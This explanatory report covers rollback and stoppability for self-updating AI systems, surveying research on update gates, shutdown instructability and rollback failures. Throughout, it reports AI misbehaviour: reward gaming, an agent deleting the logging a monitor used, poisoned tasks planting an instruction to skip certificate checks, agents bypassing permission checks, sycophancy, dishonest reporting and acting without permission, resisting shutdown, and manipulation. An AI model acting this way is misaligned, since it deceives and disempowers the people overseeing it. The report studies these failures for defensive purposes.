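# Rollback and stoppability as safety requirements for AI systems that change their own behaviour

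## Self-updating systems, stopping and rollback: the basic ideas

A self-updating system is an AI system whose own activity changes stored state that shapes its later behaviour. This state may be the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. It may also sit outside the model, in a memory file, a library of skills or the program code that calls the model. A large language model on its own is not self-updating, because its weights stay the same after release until its developer trains a new version.

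People who build or oversee such systems often set two safety requirements for them. Stoppability is the ability of an authorised person to safely halt the system everywhere it runs and keep it halted. Rollback means replacing the running state with an earlier saved one without losing the record of what happened in between. Engineers have long done both with ordinary software, which changes only when somebody releases a new version. Both are harder with a self-updating system because it keeps producing new versions of itself, and whatever it stored before a stop is still there afterwards.

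Researchers use several names for these systems. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) call an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions or feedback update state that it can use again. Their definition includes an assistant that writes and revises its own notes, but not one that only searches a fixed collection of documents. They call a stored object's capacity to affect behaviour in a later context "reusable influence". A note can go unused for a long time and then affect a decision when a search retrieves it, so an operator cannot learn everything a system has stored by watching its current behaviour.

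### The update loop

Self-updating systems differ a great deal in their engineering, but most of them repeat the same steps. For a coding agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs), one round goes like this:

1. The system acts. It receives a bug report, reads the relevant files and edits the code.
2. It receives feedback, such as test results, a user's reply or a score from another model.
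3. It proposes changes to itself. From its record of the task and the feedback, it generates one or more candidate updates: a new note in memory, say, or a rewritten tool.
4. A gate selects. The update gate is the check that decides whether a proposed update takes effect. It may be a test suite, a human reviewer or a second model, and it may turn every candidate down.
5. The system commits the selected update, which from then on affects live behaviour.
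6. The changed system acts again, and its next round of experience comes from the changed version.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write the middle of this loop as three operations. In slightly simplified notation:

Dₜ ~ Q(· | Sₜ, Xₜ)  Δₜ ~ Select(Dₜ)  Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ)

Here Sₜ is the stored state at round t, and Xₜ is the experience that feeds the update. Dₜ is the set of candidates, Δₜ is the candidate that the gate selects, and F is the operation that writes it into the state. The sign ~ means the step is partly random, so the same experience may yield different candidates on a second run. An operator who did not save a state therefore cannot count on recreating it by rerunning the same tasks. As Gong and colleagues point out, the notation does not require Sₜ₊₁ to be better or safer than Sₜ.

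Whether it is safer depends largely on what the gate checks. Chen and colleagues separate the estimate a gate can use of how useful a candidate is from the condition it can use to represent the safety evidence and authorisation the candidate needs. A high score on the current task is evidence of usefulness, but it does not give the system permission to reuse the change elsewhere.

Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, goes through the whole loop in commercial use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor serves a version of the model to users, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their interactions with it, and converts the users' responses into reward signals. A training run then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor deploys the new version if it passes a set of evaluations without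 significant regressions. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can produce four or five new versions a day.

The feedback step in this loop has already gone wrong at least once. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Because discarded examples brought no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

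### What can change

An update can alter any of several parts of a system:

- weights, where the effect of a change may spread across many parameters and be hard to locate afterwards
- memory, such as user preferences, notes and summaries of past sessions
- skills, which are stored procedures, written as instructions or scripts, that the agent can call again
- tools, the programs that the agent runs, such as a file editor
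- workflows, the order in which the system does things, for instance attempting a task three times and keeping the best result
- the evaluator, meaning the tests, scoring model or reward that judges candidate updates
- the update procedure itself, which proposes updates and decides which ones to admit

Gong and colleagues also count the hardware and the basic execution layer, since AI systems now help to design both.

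Changes to the evaluator or the update procedure have more far-reaching effects than other changes. An unsafe skill affects the tasks that call it, but if the system revises its procedure for admitting skills to skip the security check, every skill it admits from then on may be unsafe.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish three kinds of change using the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could change how it works by adding a line to its own instructions telling it to run the tests first. It could change how it learns by altering the rule that picks its training examples, so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. Or it could replace its method for revising such rules, for example by searching over several candidate rules instead of adjusting a single one.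 Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that make this last kind of change and then reuse the new method in later rounds. Other authors use the term more loosely.

### Persistence, mutable scope and loop closure

Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems by three properties, which need not rise or fall together.

Persistence is how long the effects of an update last. If an agent revises its answer several times within one task and then discards everything, its updates have very little persistence. An agent that keeps notes carries the effects into later sessions, and a model trained on those notes carries them further still. As persistence grows, an operator gains less from ending a session.

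Mutable scope is the set of parts that an update may alter. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code while the underlying language model stays fixed. Over 80 rounds, the changes included a more precise file editor and a workflow that attempts a task several times and picks the best result. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent could not alter the procedure that maintains the archive of versions and chooses which one to modify next.

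A later system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), can change more of itself. It puts the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications into one editable program, so it can rewrite its own method of improvement. In the main experiments, it could not change how versions were evaluated or how parent versions were chosen. The improvements that emerged included persistent memory and performance tracking. This matters for rollback because such a system can create new places to store state, and a list of files to save that was drawn up at launch may not include them.

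Loop closure is the extent to which the loop runs without outside intervention. A system can improve steadily even when its loop closure is quite low. Warp's *Build a self-improving agent*, a guide for software teams, describes one agent that sorts incoming bug reports and a second that reviews the past week's human corrections to the first. The second agent then proposes edits to the first agent's skill file as a pull request, a proposed change that a person reads and either merges or rejects. The guide advises against skipping this review, on the grounds that a bad change that goes unnoticed creates more work than it saves.

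| System | What an update changes | What stays outside its reach | Update gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Model weights | Reward logic, which Cursor's engineers revise | Evaluation suites |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including tools and workflow | Language model, archive, choice of parent | The new version must run and still be able to edit code |
| Hyperagents (main experiments) | The agent's code and its method of improvement | Language model, evaluation, choice of parent | Benchmark scores, which weight the choice of parents |
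| Warp's bug-sorting agent | One companion skill file | The shared base skill | A human reviewer |

Composer and Warp's agent are products for everyday use. The other two are research systems that ran inside sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can affect.

### Two coding agents and one workaround

Gong and colleagues use two imaginary coding agents to show why persistence matters. Both agents run into a permission check, the step at which software confirms that they may do what they are attempting, and both find the same way to skip it. One agent produces its unsafe repair and keeps nothing, while the other stores the workaround as a reusable skill. Because the repair earned a high task score and the gate checks only task scores, the skill goes into the library and later tasks call it.

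Some agents already store skills in this way. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, for example, creates skills from experience and improves them during use. An experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, which Pu and colleagues summarise, closely parallels the unsafe part of the story. Poisoned benchmark tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip the certificate checks that protect web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

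Suppose the operators of the skill-storing agent saved a copy of it on Monday, the agent stored the workaround on Tuesday, and somebody notices on Thursday. Stopping the agent on Thursday ends its current activity but leaves the skill in the library. If the operators restart the agent on Friday from the same stored state, it can use the workaround on its first task. Rolling back to Monday's copy changes what will run next. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that safety tests often measure whether a defence blocked a harmful action, and that unless testers also track the stored state afterwards, they cannot tell from the score whether the cause was repaired or the event was only stopped. Stopping the agent that kept nothing leaves no stored workaround behind, although the agent may find it again if it meets the same check.

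To roll back, the operators need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state at one moment, complete enough to run again. Restoring only the model's weights would not remove the workaround, because it is in the skill library and the weights never changed. The operators also need to know which checkpoint to trust. A known-good state is only a saved state that passed a stated set of checks at a stated time. If the checks measured only task completion, Wednesday's copy, which contains the workaround, would pass too, perhaps with a better score than Monday's.

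Restoring Monday's files does not by itself change the live state, the version that is running. A second copy of the agent may be at work on another server, or the first may still hold Thursday's skills in its working memory and write them back to disk. Operators therefore normally need to stop the system before they roll it back, and to check afterwards what is running. Pu and colleagues note that even before a rollback, the running system can differ from the one reviewers approved, since a skill library can drift while the base model stays the same.

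An audit trail lets the operators check on Friday what happened on Tuesday. It is an append-only record of updates, approvals, actions, stops and rollbacks that the system itself cannot rewrite. If the log is part of the checkpointed state, restoring Monday's copy erases the evidence of how the skill got in. If the agent can edit the log, the record may be wrong even before a rollback. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, cited by Pu and colleagues, a candidate version removed the logging that a hidden detector relied on without fixing the faulty behaviour. For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept a complete archive of code changes and evaluations, citing rollback and later analysis as reasons.

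Restoring the files does not undo every consequence of Tuesday's update. A descendant is a later version, or an item such as a skill or summary, that derives from an earlier state. For example, Nous Research says that Hermes Agent has an optional process, off by default, in which a language model merges overlapping skills. If this process merged the workaround with another skill, an operator who then deleted the original by name could miss the merged version. A model trained on the agent's workflows might also learn the workaround, and that model may belong to a different team with its own checkpoints. An external effect is a change that the system has made outside its own state, such as a payment, a message or a physical movement. If the agent used the workaround on Wednesday to delete a customer's records, restoring Monday's checkpoint will not bring them back.

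Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, including shutdown and changes to itself, without resisting or manipulating the people who correct it. Pu and colleagues distinguish it from human control, which requires practical means to inspect, interrupt or correct a system. Either can exist without the other. For example, operators may halt an agent that would have resisted if it could, while a fully cooperative agent may keep running for hours because the stop order never reached one of its copies.

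## Why testing updates beforehand is not enough

Testing each update before it goes live reduces the number of harmful updates that get through, but even a test that rarely makes a mistake will pass some if it is used on enough updates. Operators of a system that keeps changing therefore also need a way to stop it and return it to an earlier state after a harmful update goes live.

### How small risks add up

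If each committed update has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 updates is harmful is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A system that commits four or five updates a day, the rate at which Cursor can produce new versions of Composer, would reach 200 in six or seven weeks.

The total risk stays small if the risk per update falls quickly enough. If the risk of update n is 0.01/n², the first update carries a 1% risk, the second 0.25% and the tenth 0.01%. The sum of these risks never exceeds 0.01 × π²/6, or about 1.64%, however many updates are made. The chance of at least one harmful update cannot exceed this sum, even if the updates are not independent.

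By update 200, the risk must have fallen to one in four million, which is hard to achieve and harder to demonstrate. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) calculates that showing a gate wrongly approves at most 5% of bad cases takes about 59 separate bad cases with no wrong approvals. For a rate of one in four million, the same calculation gives about 12 million cases, though the gate can wrongly approve a larger share of them if harmful proposals are rare to begin with.

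The 87% figure is correct only if updates are independent, and real updates are not. If harmful updates come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower. But an update that weakens the gate raises the risk of every later update.

### The dual conditions

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit the total risk and still let a system improve indefinitely. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposed update if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things, which he calls the dual conditions:

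Σ δₙ < ∞  and  Σ TPRₙ = ∞

If the first sum is finite, there is a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe update. If the second sum is infinite, the gate keeps accepting safe updates without limit. The second condition is needed because a gate that rejects every update trivially meets the first.

Scrivens proves that classifier gates cannot meet both conditions under certain assumptions. A classifier gate computes some features of a proposed update and accepts or rejects it on that basis. A learned safety model with a pass mark is one example. The proof starts from a limit on any single decision:

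TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here C and β depend on how much safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features the gate uses. Because of this overlap, a gate that accepts fewer unsafe updates must also accept fewer safe ones. If δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1, as in the 0.01/n² schedule, the sum of the TPRₙ is at most a constant times the sum of 1/n^(pβ), which is finite if pβ is greater than 1. Scrivens assumes enough overlap for some valid β to satisfy this condition. The expected number of safe updates the gate accepts is therefore finite, and at some point the system effectively stops improving.

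The theorem also assumes that the mix of safe and unsafe proposals stays the same over time, and that updates are continuous changes to numerical parameters. The second assumption is a serious restriction, because notes, skills and program code are text. Scrivens accepts that a gate may be able to learn the exact boundary between safe and unsafe when the possible changes are discrete. The result therefore applies most directly to systems that adjust their weights. It also leaves out schedules that fall only just fast enough, such as 1/(n ln² n), under which the best possible classifier may meet both conditions.

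Scrivens also calculates a ceiling for a finite number of updates, which covers those slow schedules too. In one example, the feature distributions are bell-shaped with centres one standard deviation apart, and the false-acceptance rates can add up to 1. Over 100 updates, each decision can have a false-acceptance rate of 1%, and the best classifier accepts about nine of 100 safe updates. Over a million updates, the rate must be one in a million, and the best classifier accepts about 87 safe updates in total. Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier may be adequate for a team that plans a few dozen updates.

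### Proving that an update is safe

Scrivens instead proposes a gate that accepts an update only when it can prove the update safe, which makes δₙ zero by construction. His example starts from a robot controller known to be safe on a fixed list of journeys. Let m be the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle on any of them, and let L be a number such that moving the controller's parameters by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most L × d. Any controller within a distance r = m/L of the original then also avoids the obstacles, so the gate only has to measure how far the new parameters are from the original ones. When the system nears the edge of this ball of safe parameters, it runs the full safety check on its current controller and draws a new ball around that controller.

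In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tried both approaches on a simulated robot whose controller had 240 parameters. All 18 classifier gates failed the dual conditions, including one with 100% accuracy on its training data. This illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because a gate with a fixed pass mark has a roughly constant false-acceptance rate, and a constant rate adds up to infinity. The ball gate accepted all 500 proposals it was given with no false acceptances, but those proposals were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. At the classifiers' step size, it accepted nothing. Scrivens's figures for a million updates, 87 acceptances for a classifier and about 500,000 for a verifier, therefore compare ordinary steps with very small ones.

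The guarantee is also weaker for language models. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B (7.6 billion parameters) but had to estimate L from samples, and counted the model as safe if it passed a set of test prompts. With ten prompts, the full check found no violations over 200 training steps. With 50 prompts, the model failed the check 20 times out of 49, and the final model did not pass. A proof of this kind covers only the stated definition of safety. It also needs a known-good state at the centre of the ball, so a team using one has to check and save such states anyway.

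### When the evaluator is wrong

The evaluator that a gate relies on may overrate the updates it is meant to judge. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, designed a gate with this problem in mind. It works in five steps:

1. The system freezes the candidate update, so that nobody can tune it to the test.
2. The everyday evaluator compares the candidate with the current version on fresh samples.
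3. On a separate calibration sample, the gate compares the everyday evaluator's scores with those of a trusted reference procedure, to estimate how far the evaluator overrates the candidate.
4. The gate subtracts this bias and an allowance for sampling error. The result must exceed a set margin, and the candidate must not do much worse on a list of protected capabilities. It must also pass fixed checks, for example on tool permissions.
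5. The candidate runs on a limited share of live work before the system commits it.

The gate allows an error probability proportional to 1/j² for the jth candidate, so the total stays bounded, as with the 0.01/n² schedule.

Lonkar tested the statistical part in a simulation with random scores and no actual agent. Each condition had 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates. Each candidate was equally likely to be useful (a true effect of +0.25) or harmful (−0.10). The pass mark was +0.05. Lonkar compared the full gate with a naive one that skipped the calibration step.

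When the evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25, the naive gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. With that bias, harmful candidates scored +0.15 on average, well above the pass mark. By chance, about three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful candidates, so the naive gate probably failed in every campaign where it could. Increasing the samples from 5,000 to 80,000 per candidate made no difference, because more data does not remove the evaluator's bias. At biases of 0 and 0.10, the naive gate accepted no harmful candidates.

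The calibrated gate accepted no harmful updates in any of these conditions, but with 5,000 samples it accepted only 52.6% to 76.2% of the useful ones, while the naive gate accepted all of them. With 20,000 samples, the calibrated gate also accepted all of them. Its protection depends on a representative calibration sample. When Lonkar deliberately used a sample that showed a bias of 0.05 instead of the true 0.25, the calibrated gate accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns.

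Evaluators in real use can fail without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi examined a gate on the agent platform of their company, Uniphore, in which a language model scored how varied a set of training data was. In one configuration, the model returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and reported no error. They caught this with a test that any team can run on its own gate. They deleted the information about balance from the input, and the score did not change.

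Reusing the same test set causes a further problem, because later proposals adapt to it. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a machine-learning program over 200 rounds, then checked the accepted changes on data that the gates had never used. Depending on the method, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not improvements. These changes were not necessarily harmful, but the gates accepted them on misleading evidence.

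A stricter gate does not always slow progress. Sun and colleagues built one that shows the proposing model only which change, if any, it accepted, and that requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. It made no false acceptances. With the smaller test set, it accepted about a quarter as many changes as a gate that took the best score, yet the final performance was almost the same. A cruder correction, which divided the permitted error evenly over all possible comparisons, achieved only about a third of the improvement. At the extreme, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that may go indefinitely without accepting a change.

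### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was not a self-updating system, since people designed and released the update, but the release process had the same weakness as an automated gate.

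The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The combined update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and later called this "the wrong call".

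OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see the problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In that time, a system with Composer's five-hour cycle could have produced four more versions, each built on the faulty one. Its operators would have to halt the update loop before they could restore anything, which is a large part of the case for stoppability.

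Testing does catch some faults before release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update because it still had the earlier version. Wang and Qi measured how much keeping the earlier version matters, using a customer-service agent on simulated airline tasks. When they restored a saved copy of the agent's instructions, its behaviour matched the original as closely as repeated runs of the original matched each other. They then hid the old instructions and asked a language model to write a change that would undo the update. After three attempts, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before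 the update was on average 16 percentage points lower than normal variation between runs would explain.

### Why the audit trail must survive a rollback

If a rollback also restores an old copy of the log, it erases evidence that operators need to find out what went wrong. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, reported that its work had got worse. Anthropic had made three changes, each affecting a different share of the traffic on a different schedule. The company explains that together these looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), one reason was that staff were using different builds from the public. To separate the effects of changes like these, investigators need a dated record of which change reached which users.

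The record matters even more when the system wrote the change itself, because no engineer can remember making it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes logging every change to an agent's rules as an event, so that engineers can replay a run as it was before the change and see where the behaviour begins to differ. Nobody has yet tested this design on a self-improving agent. For similar reasons, Chen and colleagues recommend isolating a harmful item and recording what derives from it before deleting it.

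Operators also need to know which version of a system took a given action. If a customer disputes a payment from last Wednesday, the version that made it may no longer be running. In *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) warn that when a robot plans by consulting its own history and the log names the wrong version, every memory from that period carries the error, possibly long after operators have fixed the fault. If the record is missing or wrong, operators cannot reconstruct it later. *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes that if a system did not record where its stored items came from, auditors can see only what the memory contains now and must guess which item caused an action.

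Finally, the record helps prevent the same fault from returning. A rollback returns the system to the state in which it proposed the harmful update, and the gate that approved the update is still in place. If nothing else changes, the same thing may well happen again. With a record of the fault, operators can add a test for it, as OpenAI did when it added sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

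A rollback must also preserve the count of past tests. Lonkar's gate becomes stricter with each candidate, and he rules out resetting the count after a rollback. If operators restarted the 0.01/n² schedule after every rollback, each restart could add as much as 1.64 percentage points of risk, and the total risk would no longer have a limit.

### Does easy rollback invite careless updating?

One objection to making rollback easy is that teams will check their updates less carefully if they can always undo them. This is plausible, though none of the works discussed here measured whether it happens. But such a team would be underestimating the harm a bad update can do before it is undone. Wang and Qi ran three approved changes to their airline agent on 50 tasks each. On average, the changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. About as many tasks went from failure to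 success as from success to failure, so the average score hardly changed. Rolling back a change would not have helped a customer whose booking had already gone wrong.

Wang and Qi therefore let a change go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how well the gate agrees with a trusted reference. They require both because even a good gate makes occasional mistakes, which would be permanent without rollback, and a poor gate would have the system repeatedly adopting bad changes and discarding them, however easy rollback was. On their platform, a person must still approve weight updates even though the old weights are available, because the evaluator is the same type as the one that kept returning 0.250.

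Designers can also prevent a rollback from cancelling the consequences of earlier updates. Under the scheme in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a restored version needs fresh evidence and authorisation, and it does not regain any budget the system has already spent. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that an update can pass every initial test and become unsafe later when the authorisation rules around it change, so a stricter gate would not remove the need for rollback.

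## How stop failures and rollback failures are defined

"People must be able to stop the system" is too vague for an assessor to judge whether a system meets it. For example, a system may halt promptly when asked but hide information that would give people reason to ask. The rollback requirement is just as vague. Several researchers have therefore split both requirements into narrower conditions that an assessor can check one at a time.

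### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal definition of an agent that people can stop. They call the property shutdown instructability. It is a version of corrigibility that concerns what an agent does and not what it intends, which makes it easier to test. They model one opportunity to stop as a chain of events:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The agent acts (D₁), and the human either asks it to shut down (H = 0) or does not. The agent then responds (D₂), and either the agent and any subagents it created all shut down (S = 0) or the system keeps running. The model separates the agent's response from the shutdown itself because an agent may try to comply and fail, for instance if it earlier created subagents that ignore it. The human ends up better or worse off, as measured by a number U, where zero marks whatever outcome counts as acceptable.

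An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. In slightly simplified notation, with U₀ for the outcome if the system shuts down and i for the information the human has:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks for a shutdown, it happens.
- Vigilance: if E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i], then H = 0. Whenever shutting down would be better on average than continuing, the human asks for it. The agent must make sure that the human is always in a position to do this.
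- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than the acceptable level.

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It would violate obedience if it opened a new chat window after a user ended the conversation. It would violate vigilance if it steered the conversation so that a user it was harming never asked it to stop. The averages in the vigilance condition depend on what the agent will actually do, not on what the human believes, so a user who doesn't see the need to stop the chatbot because it deceived her does not count as vigilant.

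Caution rules out some harmful agents that meet the other two conditions. Suppose a coding agent has made itself indispensable by moving a company's billing into a program that only it can operate. If the agent keeps running, its errors cost the company 2 units, and if it stops, the loss of billing costs 10. A vigilant manager would not ask for a shutdown, and the agent would obey if she did, so it meets the first two conditions. It fails caution because U₀, the utility if it stops, is −10.

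An agent that meets all three conditions benefits the human on average. It stops whenever continuing would be worse, so the result is at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping would be acceptable.

The "do" in the obedience condition means that the condition covers what would happen if somebody asked the agent to stop, even in situations where nobody normally would. A log in which the agent halted after every request is therefore not enough to establish the condition. If nobody ever made a request, the log would contain no failures even if the agent would have ignored one. No number of tests can show that the probability of stopping is exactly 1, but 299 successful stops in a row show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops succeed, provided the tests resemble the situations in which people will need to stop the system.

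Vigilance and caution are harder to check, because both depend on what is good for the human. Carey and Everitt point out that if engineers could write that down, they could build an agent to pursue it. In practice, an assessor has to use substitutes, such as whether operators notice faults planted by a tester. Shutdown instructability also depends on both the agent and the particular human, so a finding about one operator may not hold for another. If the system updates itself, the behaviour that the assessor tested may also change.

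The definition permits some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could still qualify, because letting it continue would be beneficial overall. The definition also leaves "shut down" to be specified for each system. Cutting the power is a poor way to stop an agent that runs an electricity network, and it doesn't work if the agent has passed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt suggest that, ideally, the agent should stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. None of the earlier design proposals they examined guarantees all three conditions without strong assumptions.

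### Six scenarios of stop failure

A stop can also fail because of the people and institutions around the agent. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, sets out six scenarios:

- The liquidated portfolio: an agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Reversing the trades afterwards is slow, costly and incomplete.
- The kitchen fire: an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person present is a child who has no account and does not understand the system.
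- The desalination plant: an agent diverts electricity to its own computation and takes down the plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.
- The dual-use catastrophe: a system gets around the safeguard on another model's dangerous capabilities. The evidence that would justify a stop may become scarcer as the stakes rise, and the system may resist.
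- The drifting assistant: an ordinary assistant moves beyond its task in small, reasonable steps, none of which justifies a stop.
- The unstable approach: a pilot continues an unstable landing approach when the rules require a go-around, which means climbing away and trying again. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around.

The system resists only in the dual-use scenario. The kitchen fire, the drifting assistant and the unstable approach are all failures of vigilance in Carey and Everitt's sense, because stopping would have been better and nobody made an effective request to stop. They need different remedies. The oven needs a switch that anyone can use, and the assistant needs a monitor that checks many steps together. For pilots, the aviation industry has turned to automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

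Perez gives a real case showing that a working, labelled button does not guarantee a stop. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, though one later case is not enough to show that the campaign made the difference.

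### Stopping without cause

The opposite error is to stop a system that should have kept running. An escalator's emergency stop takes effect immediately, and pressing it needlessly can injure riders. Perez also describes an AI agent that accepted orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it halted on request.

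Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to a coding agent inside an AI company. They identify four ways the command to kill an instance of the agent can be unsafe. Staff may fail to give it when the agent is misbehaving, give it too late, give it too early, or give it while the agent is working normally. An unwarranted kill could interrupt an operation after it has deleted old data but before it has written the new data, leave shared files locked, or make staff less willing to act on the next command, when it is justified.

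A justified stop order can also go wrong, for example by reaching the wrong instance or by leaving helper processes running after the main one ends. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about AI companies in general and used a language model to generate candidate scenarios, so their list describes possible failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition covers only missed stops, so a human who always asked for a shutdown would satisfy it. An assessor therefore needs to count false stops too.

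### Stop conditions fixed in advance

A written rule can also trigger a stop. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, define a stop condition for models that update themselves while working on a problem. It is a yes-or-no test, fixed in advance, that uses only information available at the time. If the answer is yes, the system must skip the update, leave its state unchanged, roll back, abandon the task or refer the decision to an outside reviewer.

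Their minimum list of reasons to stop includes a failed safety test, an exceeded budget, a version mismatch, missing records of which state the model read, and being unable to restore the full earlier state. The system may have to stop even when the update would have solved the problem.

Zou and Donz treat a stop condition as invalid if somebody relaxes it after an unfavourable result "without recording a new protocol". To see why, suppose a rule stops 90% of harmful updates and 5% of harmless ones. Passing then lowers the odds that an update is harmful by a factor of 0.95/0.10, or about 9.5. But if the team loosens the limit every time the rule triggers a stop, every update passes, and passing gives no evidence about whether an update is harmful.

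If a team has a good reason to change a limit, such as a faulty measurement, it can record a new protocol, keep the old result in the audit trail and run fresh tests under the new limit.

The team must also specify in advance which harms a stop condition covers, because any update that changes an agent's behaviour makes the agent worse by some measure, as Zou and Donz prove. For example, if an update makes an action less likely, the agent does worse on a measure that rewards only that action. Zou and Donz have not tested these rules in a running system.

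### Six ways a rollback can fail

The coding agent stored a way around a permission check on Tuesday, and its operators want to restore Monday's copy. This rollback can fail in six ways.

The operators may have nothing usable to restore if they kept Monday's files but not everything needed to run them. According to Lonkar, a complete recovery package may include the earlier configuration, the memory formats it can read, the versions of its tools and outside services, its feature and routing settings, and any steps needed to convert data back. Checkpoints also differ in what they cover. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a checkpoint of an agent framework's own state leaves out the agent's working files and running programs. Even a snapshot of a whole virtual machine can miss state that the framework keeps elsewhere. Many designs have no way to roll back. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback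 mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

A rollback may fail completely or in part. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot arm. They activated upgraded skills, introduced disturbances such as sensor noise and delays, and attempted 48 rollbacks in each of five runs. The system was built to support rollback, but only about 80% of the attempts restored a safe, working state.

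A partial restoration is easier to miss. A process that the checkpoint does not cover may keep running with its newer state, leaving the system a mixture of two versions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an example involving a server's cache of intermediate results for text that a model has already processed. An agent abandoned a line of work, and its next request no longer contained the discarded text, but the server still held the cached results. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these leftovers changed a decision that should have been protected, and rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

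The record may not match the live state. For example, the log may show that Monday's version is running when one server still has Thursday's. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar failure with permissions, in which staff withdraw a permission but the running system keeps using it through a stored credential. An assessor who reads only the log or the written policy would find nothing wrong.

The restored version may fail current checks. Monday's copy passed Monday's checks, but by Friday the operators may have added a test for the workaround, or an outside service may have stopped accepting the requests the old version sends. *Always-On Agents* warns that a rollback can also restore a permission somebody has since revoked. So the operators need to run Friday's checks on Monday's copy before it goes live.

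A harmful item's influence may survive in descendants, such as a merged skill or a model trained on the agent's workflows. Chen and colleagues argue that operators should describe a rollback as limited in scope unless caches, inherited model components and downstream agents have also passed tests for leftover influence. They apply the same standard to deletion, so removing one visible record is not enough if anything can still reuse the item's influence.

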